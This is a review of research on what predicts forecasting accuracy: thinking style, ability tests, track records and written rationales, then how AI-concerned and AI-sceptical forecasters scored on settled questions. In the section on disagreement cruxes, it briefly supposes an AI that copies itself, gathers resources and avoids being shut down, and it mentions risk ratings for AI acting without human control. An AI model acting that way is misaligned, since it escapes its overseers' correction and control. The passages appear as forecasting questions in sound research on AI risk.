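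### The missing measure of thinking style

None of these researchers measured thinking style. Donaldson and colleagues suggested that conservatives did worse because they are more often hedgehogs, but they based this only on a 2003 meta-analysis by Jost and colleagues, and later research found a weaker link between conservatism and rigidity. Donaldson and colleagues' own data give the idea little support. They rated how absolute each prediction's wording was, and confident language is one mark of a hedgehog. Politicians used more absolute wording, as did journalists with long experience, but political leaning had no significant effect.

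The study of the Journal's economists compares each economist with their own usual forecasts, which removes the constant effect of any stable trait, including a dogmatic temperament. This rules out one way thinking style might explain the result, because a Republican who is always overconfident or optimistic is so under presidents of both parties, and that can't produce a gap that opens only when Republicans hold office.

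Thinking style could still affect how strongly an economist's political beliefs influence their forecasts. The average gap of 0.45 points might mean that all Republican economists are more optimistic under their own presidents by a similar amount. It might also mean that Republican hedgehogs are 0.8 points more optimistic and Republican foxes only 0.1, which gives the same average if there are equal numbers of each. The second possibility would resemble Tetlock's finding that extreme views harmed hedgehogs' accuracy much more than foxes'. If the first is true, open-minded economists are as prone to this bias as dogmatic ones, and following Tetlock's advice to prefer foxes would not protect against it.

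Without a measure of thinking style, nobody can tell which of these is true, or whether politics or style affected these forecasters' accuracy more. The economists' names are public, so researchers could ask them to fill in a style questionnaire and match the answers to their past forecasts. But some economists' thinking styles may have changed since the 1980s, and those who agree to take part may be more open-minded than those who refuse.

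## Later tests of whether thinking style predicts accuracy

The Good Judgment Project let researchers retest the link between thinking style and accuracy with more people and better-controlled conditions than Tetlock had in the 1980s. The project measured its volunteers' thinking styles before they made any forecasts, then scored them on questions that intelligence agencies had chosen.

Mellers and colleagues analysed the first two years, from September 2011 to April 2013. To get stable scores, they kept only the 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. They could choose from 199 questions, such as whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt or who would win Taiwan's presidential election, and they answered 121 on average. Questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, and people could revise their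 forecasts during that time. The researchers compared each Brier score with other people's scores on the same question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones.

Forecasters differed widely in skill, and the differences lasted. The average raw Brier score was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.53 for giving every outcome equal odds. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The gap between these groups persisted for the rest of the two years, which suggests that accuracy was not mostly luck and that traits could help predict it.

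The table shows the correlation between each trait or circumstance and Brier scores. Lower scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people with more of the trait tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | -0.10 |
| Need for closure | 0.03 |
| Being a hedgehog rather than a fox | 0.09 |
| Reasoning test (completing visual patterns) | -0.23 |
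| Political knowledge (two tests) | -0.18 and -0.20 |
| One-off training in probability | -0.17 |
| Working in a team | -0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | -0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | -0.49 |

Mellers and colleagues report that open-mindedness was the only one of the three style measures with a significant link to accuracy. That makes the fox–hedgehog measure sound worse than it was, because its correlation with accuracy was practically the same size (0.09, against 0.10 for open-mindedness). In a group of 743, any correlation beyond about 0.07 passes the usual 5% test, so they presumably applied a stricter one. Hedgehogs did forecast worse, as Tetlock would expect, but the difference was tiny.

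The researchers then used multiple regression, which estimates how much each measure adds to the prediction when the others are held constant. Their first regression included intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. Together these had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy and explained about 18% of the variance in it. Intelligence had a coefficient of -0.18 and political knowledge -0.15, so a person one standard deviation more intelligent than another, but otherwise equal on these measures, had on average a Brier score about 0.18 standard deviations lower (better). Open-mindedness was not a statistically significant predictor.

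Adding people's behaviour during the tournament raised the correlation to 0.64, which accounts for 41% of the differences in accuracy. How often people revised their forecasts had by far the largest coefficient, at -0.45. In a more complex model that also allowed for noise in the intelligence and knowledge tests, open-mindedness did have a significant effect, but it was the smallest of the seven, at -0.07.

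How often people revised their forecasts was barely related to how open-minded they said they were (a correlation of 0.05) or to being a fox (0.02), although foxes are supposed to revise readily. Revising helps partly because someone who returns to a question after a month has seen another month's news. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, the advantage of frequent revisers disappeared, while the other links to accuracy remained strong. Frequent revision is therefore probably as much a sign of effort as of open-mindedness.

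### Correcting for unreliable questionnaires

Style might have looked weak because the questionnaires measured it badly. Psychologists can estimate what a correlation would be without the random error in the two measures:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the accuracy scores)

The open-mindedness scale had a reliability of 0.65, and the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.10 for this measurement error raises it to about 0.13 (0.10 ÷ √(0.65 × 0.88)). If both measures were perfectly reliable, open-mindedness would therefore explain less than 2% of the differences in accuracy.

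The other tests were noisy too. The same correction raises the correlation from 0.23 to 0.29 for the reasoning test and from about 0.2 to 0.27 for political knowledge. So noise doesn't explain why open-mindedness predicted accuracy less well than ability and knowledge did. The correction also assumes that errors are random, so it can't fix slanted wording. And it doesn't much help someone choosing forecasters, who has only the noisy questionnaire scores.

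### Why style looked weaker than in 2005

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed 89 correlations between accuracy and forecasters' traits, behaviour or past results. They give the correlation between fox scores and calibration in Tetlock's study as 0.30 in one place and 0.35 in another. Both figures are more than three times as large as the correlation Mellers and colleagues found.

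These figures measure slightly different things. Calibration is only one part of the Brier score, and the part that caution improves most directly. Atanasov and Himmelstein also analysed all four years of the Good Judgment Project and found that most forecasters were fairly well calibrated, while the best stood out for their discrimination. People whose first forecasts were closer to 0% or 100% were slightly more accurate than others. If few people in a group are badly overconfident, a style that protects against overconfidence can't improve accuracy much.

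The forecasters were also different. Tetlock's hedgehogs were professionals who did worse on their own subjects, perhaps because they had theories to defend there. A volunteer who forecasts both Greek debt ratings and a Taiwanese election may have no grand theory about either. Atanasov and Himmelstein think it plausible that the fox–hedgehog scale still helps identify accurate experts, even though it doesn't predict accuracy in a tournament open to anyone.

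Most of the volunteers considered themselves open-minded. They averaged 5.91 on a scale from 1 to 7, and nobody scored below 4. When people differ little on a trait, it can explain little of the difference in their accuracy. Suppose open-mindedness scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 in a population and a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy. Among the volunteers, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, the correlation would fall to about 0.12.

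The 10-item fox–hedgehog scale that Atanasov and Himmelstein used was especially poor, with a reliability of only 0.31. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.08 among 311 people, which could easily be due to chance, and they conclude that Tetlock's finding "did not replicate". But correcting for noise raises the correlation to about 0.17, with a margin of error from about -0.07 to 0.40. The true effect could be zero or as large as the one Tetlock found in 2005, so the result is much better evidence against the questionnaire than against the idea behind it.

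Tetlock's main questions were about events one to five years ahead, while the project's usually closed within months. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Tetlock later wrote that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. On questions that nobody can predict well, forecasters do well by avoiding bold predictions, which suits foxes. On a question that closes in three months, checking the news probably matters more.

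Atanasov and Himmelstein also suggest that the fox–hedgehog scale may have become too famous, since people who have read that foxes forecast better can describe themselves as foxes. Comparing the two studies can't show which of these explanations matters most, because the studies differ in all these ways at once.

### Questionnaires against track records

The US intelligence agencies ran a follow-up, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in 2018 and 2019. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used it to study 326 unpaid volunteers and 547 people they recruited and paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

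Among the volunteers, open-mindedness correlated with accuracy at 0.15 to 0.20, depending on how the researchers scored it, which is higher than in the Good Judgment Project. Thinking style explained almost as much of the difference in accuracy between people as intelligence did, although education explained more than either.

Among the paid workers, the correlation between thinking style and accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.04. The scale's reliability had dropped from 0.64 to 0.24, perhaps because some workers rushed through the statements. The extra noise alone should have reduced the correlation to about 0.1, so it explains some of the fall but probably not all. Numerical reasoning tests predicted accuracy in both groups, and did so better among the paid workers, with correlations of up to 0.30. Those tests have right answers, so people can't score well by describing themselves flatteringly.

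Himmelstein and colleagues then compared how well tests, questionnaires and track records predicted accuracy. They sorted the volunteers' questions by when they closed, then used the first 60 to measure each person's record, the next 64 to fit their statistical models and the last 64 to test the models' predictions. The tests and questionnaires, which people had completed at the start and which covered intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, predicted later accuracy with a correlation of 0.22. A simple average of past scores had a correlation of 0.28. The best measure of past performance, which adjusted for how early people made their forecasts and how well each question separated good forecasters from bad ones, had a correlation of 0.41. Adding the tests and questionnaires to it did not improve the prediction (0.39).

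Tests and questionnaires were most useful at the beginning, when nobody had a track record. In both years, past performance became the better predictor once about 20 questions had closed. Even so, giving more weight to volunteers who did well on the initial tests worked surprisingly well. It improved the Brier score of the crowd's average forecast from 0.271 to 0.239, almost the same as the 0.238 from weighting by the best measure of past performance. Most of the gain came from having some way to identify skilled forecasters.

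Atanasov and Himmelstein compared more predictors, using data from 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and checked how well measures from one half predicted accuracy on the other. For traits such as intelligence, they used test scores. In the table, a positive correlation means that people with higher scores were more accurate. The last column shows how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people would be more accurate, assuming scores are roughly normally distributed.

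| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Higher scorer is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 | 77% |
| Closeness to the group's combined forecast | 0.60 | 70% |
| Revising in small steps | 0.45 | 65% |
| Revising often | 0.32 | 60% |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | 53% |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 | 53% |
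| Being a fox | 0.08 | 53% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

Choosing the more open-minded of two people is only slightly better than tossing a coin for picking the more accurate forecaster. In a combined model that left out past accuracy, open-mindedness added too little to be worth including.

Closeness to the group's forecast predicts accuracy because crowds are usually more accurate than most of their members. It can be measured as soon as several people have answered a question, before the outcome is known. But it penalises anyone who is right when the crowd is wrong, and Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that it may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views.

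Track records predict accuracy less well from one season to the next. The figure of 0.74 compares questions from the same period. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the correlation between seasons at about 0.45, while AI Impacts, citing Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, gives 0.65. The best-known use of track records was the project's selection of the top 2% of each year's forecasters as "superforecasters", who then worked together in elite teams. The project selected them by accuracy alone, although some popular accounts say it chose the foxiest people. About 70% of superforecasters kept this status from one year to the next, though working with other excellent forecasters probably helped.

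### Short tests for forecasters

A track record takes months to build, so researchers have tried to replace it with a short test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. That is a correlation of about 0.87, which is higher than the 0.74 correlation between two halves of a person's record. The 75% therefore probably refers to variation in underlying skill, estimated after removing the noise in individual scores.

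Petrov, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, shortened the process in another way. In an adaptive test, each person's earlier answers determine the next task, so people skip tasks that are far too easy or too hard for them. The researchers chose the most informative tasks from a larger set and checked them on a separate group. In that group, people's scores were closely related to how well they forecast.

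Both tests use tasks that measure ability. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the tasks that predict forecasting skill involve recognising and extending patterns, reasoning about probabilities, and applying rules for making decisions. The article also says the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

This research suggests that ability accounts for much of forecasting skill, but it doesn't rule out a role for thinking style. A careful person may do better on such tasks partly because they check their first answer. In the Good Judgment Project, people with higher open-mindedness scores tended to score higher on one test of resisting tempting wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.22. If style improves test scores, comparing people with equal scores will miss part of its effect.

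### Style in written reasons

Researchers can also judge how people think from what they write. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse the reasons people gave for their forecasts.

One program measured two kinds of complexity in writing. Dialectical complexity is high when a writer weighs conflicting points of view, often using "however". Elaborative complexity is high when a writer gives many reasons for the same conclusion, often using "moreover". A combined score, integrative complexity, measures how much the writer notices different perspectives and connects them.

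Another program looked for comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens. For example, when forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would launch a medium- or long-range missile during the summer of 2019, one wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, a first step in estimating how often such launches happen. The researchers trained the program on pairs of answers to 100 questions, where only one answer in each pair used a comparison class.

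They applied these tools to two sets of data. The first came from 485 paid forecasters who worked without teams in 2019 and wrote 27,507 explanations. The second came from the Good Judgment Project and covered 69,263 forecasts over four years. The table shows the correlations with accuracy. A positive number means that people whose explanations had more of a feature were more accurate. The Good Judgment Project figures for elaborative complexity and length appear in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review.

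| Feature of the written reasons | Paid forecasters, 2019 | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Integrative complexity | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Tentative words such as "maybe" | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Length | 0.12 | 0.22 |

These correlations are about two to three times as large as those for the questionnaires in the Good Judgment Project. They also fit Tetlock's earlier findings. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that his experts were less overconfident when their explanations were more balanced (a correlation of about 0.36) and better calibrated when their reasoning was more complex (0.31).

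Dialectical complexity, integrative complexity and comparison classes all predicted accuracy significantly better than the length of an explanation did. Length could still explain part of their link to accuracy, because longer explanations have more room for words like "however" and people who write more may be trying harder. Among the paid forecasters, length had a correlation of more than 0.70 with complexity. If the correlation between length and dialectical complexity is 0.70, controlling for length reduces the correlation between dialectical complexity and accuracy only from 0.20 to about 0.16.

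The larger figures for the Good Judgment Project probably overstate the effect of personal style. The project trained many of its forecasters to use comparison classes and put many in teams, where they had to justify their forecasts to one another. Training and teamwork both made people more accurate and changed how they wrote. The data also included superforecasters, whom the project had selected for accuracy and who had both training and teams. The paid forecasters had neither, so their correlations of 0.17 to 0.20 are a better guide to how much an individual's style matters.

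Tentative words such as "maybe" predicted accuracy among the paid forecasters but not in the Good Judgment Project, where people with training used fewer of them. This is a reason not to judge thinking style by tone, since a forecaster who writes "12%" expresses doubt more precisely than one who writes "perhaps".

In the last year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison class. Their own reports correlated with accuracy at 0.15, while the program's scores for the same people correlated with it at 0.33. The two measures correlated with each other at only 0.29. People seem to be poor judges of how they reason, which may be why questionnaires about thinking style predict accuracy so weakly.

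Using comparison classes is more a technique than a personality trait, and people can learn it through training. So reasoning like a fox on a given question may matter more than being one by temperament.

### The missing results on political views

The Good Judgment Project also measured its volunteers' political views, and told them that it was surveying them to look for what accurate forecasters have in common. But Mellers and colleagues do not include political views among their predictors, and none of the 89 correlations that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed involves them. Himmelstein and colleagues and Karvetski and colleagues also report nothing about political views.

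The project's data would allow a better test than Tetlock's. With 743 people, researchers would detect a true correlation of 0.10 about 78% of the time, twice as often as with his 284 experts. The volunteers also differed much more in their politics than in their open-mindedness.

The researchers were looking for correlates of accuracy and would probably have mentioned a strong link with politics, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence that there wasn't one. It is no evidence about a link as small as the 0.10 they reported for open-mindedness. Until someone publishes the analysis, we can't know whether political beliefs or thinking style better predicted these forecasters' accuracy.

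## How AI optimists and pessimists have done on questions now settled

Researchers have published comparisons of people's views on AI with their forecasting accuracy, which they have not done for the politics of Good Judgment Project volunteers. Since 2022 they have asked people how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be, then scored the same people's forecasts on questions that have now closed. Neither optimists nor pessimists have a clear lead so far, though most forecasters of every kind expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

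### Pace and danger

"Optimist" and "pessimist" are confusing in this debate because they mix up how fast AI will advance with how dangerous it will be. People who expect fast progress may think AI will cure most diseases or that it will kill everybody, while those who expect slow progress are pessimistic about the technology but usually optimistic about survival. Tetlock's doomsters thought human ingenuity would fail, whereas most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect ingenuity to succeed and think we will then lose control of the result. They are therefore boomsters about the pace of progress.

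Experts still link the risk from AI to the speed of its progress. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

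If those were the only two scenarios, an expert who accepted both figures would put the overall risk somewhere between 2%, if they ruled out rapid progress, and 10%, if they were sure of it. Disagreement about pace alone could therefore change the estimate by a factor of five at most. The AI-concerned and AI-sceptical groups described below differed by a factor of more than 160. They were forecasting a rarer and worse event, but disagreement about pace can hardly explain most of a gap that size.

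The same panel also expects large benefits from rapid progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, these include over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate and ten more years of life expectancy. The same expert can expect both these benefits and the fivefold increase in risk.

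The pace of AI progress involves more than one question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario AI 2027, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. They differ crucially in how far they think scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can be used to judge progress towards human-level AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because its capabilities grow faster than they are put to use. Self-driving cars, for example, have to win approval city by city.

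Almost all the questions settled so far are about the pace of AI progress. Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, and a few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against such a forecast, because even very worried forecasters put most of the risk later.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to connect forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run fears began in 2022. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They answered 172 questions, some to be settled within two or three years and others as late as 2100. They also tried to persuade each other, and the Institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

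Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Those who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their fear of AI partly reflected a general view that the world is fragile.

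About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. So the gap between the groups may have as much to do with who signed up and stayed as with what experts in general believe.

The extinction figures are also fragile. In the researchers' separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the Institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the topic. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would matter for numbers like 0.38%.

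*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can check the forecast for decades. This explanation is plausible and resembles Tetlock's account of hedgehogs. But people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone who holds the majority view will be good at predicting other people's answers, whether or not the majority is right. And if the danger does lie decades ahead, an accurate forecaster would also give extreme long-run forecasts and ordinary short-run ones.

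### The first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how people did. On four milestones in AI, these are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened:

| Milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
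| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts were both too pessimistic about AI, the superforecasters much more so. The superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal in 2035, while the experts had expected it in 2030.

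Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate.

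Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

A large difference on four questions can disappear in such an average. If each AI milestone is scored as a yes-or-no question using the group probabilities in the table, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 1.64 and the experts' is 1.17 (lower is better). The superforecasters would still draw level overall if they scored 0.055 better on each of the other 34 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute measured accuracy differently, but differences can cancel in the same way under any score that averages over topics. Accuracy on the AI questions is therefore a better guide to whom to trust on AI, while accuracy on all the questions is a better measure of general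 forecasting skill.

The four milestones are not independent evidence that the experts understand AI better, because all four depended on the same improvement in language models. An expert who was right to expect fast progress would be right on all four for that reason alone. Taking the table at face value, each result was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. These ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour if the milestones were independent, but the evidence is only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 if they amount to a single test.

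Another source provides some evidence that the difference on AI is real. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks, and had considered the actual result on MATH very unlikely. By the second year, according to the review, the researchers' forecasts of progress had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

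Participants who were more accurate in the short run did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that skill and worry are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If accuracy on these questions has a reliability of 0.5 and the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.20, the expected correlation is 0.20 × √0.5, or about 0.14, so the observed correlation would probably fall short of 0.15. Dropouts weaken the evidence further.

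The questions may also favour people who expect little to happen, since many were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't occur. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Because little happened on most of these questions, we can't learn much from them about how well people forecast unprecedented events.

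### Twenty-two people who disagreed

Because the tournament changed few minds, the Institute followed it up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 AI-sceptical participants (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 AI-concerned ones, all AI safety experts or generalist researchers who knew the subject well. They chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between these groups is larger than the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in general.

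Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts, argued on a forum and summarised each other's views on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

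| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| AI-concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' ranges still did not overlap after eight weeks. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4's release. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. By the end, participants could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their estimates changed so little.

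The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. The median sceptic also gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would kill everyone, halve the population or make life very bad within the next thousand years. The sceptics were therefore not optimists about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

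The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed mainly about how soon and how completely AI would take over. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

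Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as ours, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. This group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

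The participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers ought to change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Most were due to be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

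Good cruxes are rare because two people who give the same odds on a question can't expect its answer to bring their forecasts closer, unless those forecasts would cross. Suppose Petra puts the risk at 25% and Sam puts it at 1%, and both think there is a 25% chance that testers will find such abilities. If testers find them, Petra moves to 34% and Sam to 2.5%. If they don't, Petra moves to 22% and Sam to 0.5%. The gap will be either 31.5 or 21.5 points, and its expected size is 24 points, the same as now.

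The expected gap between Petra's and Sam's long-run forecasts can shrink if they disagree about the short-run question itself. Suppose Petra gives the question a 40% chance of resolving yes, and would move her long-run forecast to 34% if it does and 19% if it doesn't. Sam gives it 10%, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. An outsider who gives it 25% expects a gap of 21 points, down from 24. A good crux therefore needs a disagreement about the near future, but in the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Their accuracy by 2030 may therefore be of little use in judging which group is right about 2100.

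### Forecasts of 2025, scored by camp

The clearest scored comparison between people with different timelines comes from a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

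| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
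| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 also forecast higher benchmark scores. Their accuracy scores on these questions averaged -0.01, compared with 0.06 for people who expected later dates. Higher is better, and individual scores ranged from about -6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. The test covered only one year and five related benchmarks, so it could have detected only a large difference.

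The survey also covers a fairly narrow range of views. Most respondents were junior people in AI who already expected fast progress and worried about it, and it included few of the sceptics who dominate public arguments. Epoch AI grouped respondents by when they expected human-level AI, not by how dangerous they thought it would be, so the results don't show whether the more worried respondents were more accurate.

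The questions about danger that came closest to being settled were about OpenAI's own ratings of the risk its models pose. The median forecaster thought the company would probably raise its ratings for cybersecurity (60%) and for AI acting without human control (65%), and it raised both. Although the forecasters were worried about AI, they underrated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise that rating from medium to high, which it did. Many respondents hadn't expected models to give useful help to people with only basic training.

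When respondents gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, it did so about 77% of the time on average across the seven questions in the table, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Overall, they were much better calibrated than Tetlock's experts, whose 90% forecasts came true about 70% of the time. However, only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

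### The expert panel and events in 2026

Among the 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing that someone is an AI expert therefore doesn't help much in predicting what they expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2050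 (0.8 × 0.5). The median superforecaster gave the same 80% chance but an earlier year, 2047.

In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. That survey can't be compared directly with the later panel because the definitions and participants differ. But the panel also followed 264 experts and superforecasters over nine months, asking how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

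Superforecasters expected AI to beat a forecasting benchmark sooner than the other groups did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling them "bullish" and says the full report is more nuanced. Superforecasters were also more likely than experts to think AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years (69.8% against 57.5%). They now look more like believers in fast and mostly beneficial AI progress than like doubters.

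People who expect AGI soon have also changed their forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* notes that three researchers at the AI Futures Project, including Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed back their dates for AGI during 2025. In 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo brought theirs forward.

Some of the panel's forecasts already look too slow. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that the best would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

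The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, and the median superforecaster until 2028. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons at 50% success on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the horizon at 80% success grows equally fast, it would have passed eight hours in about October 2026. This extrapolation suggests that both groups were off by years.

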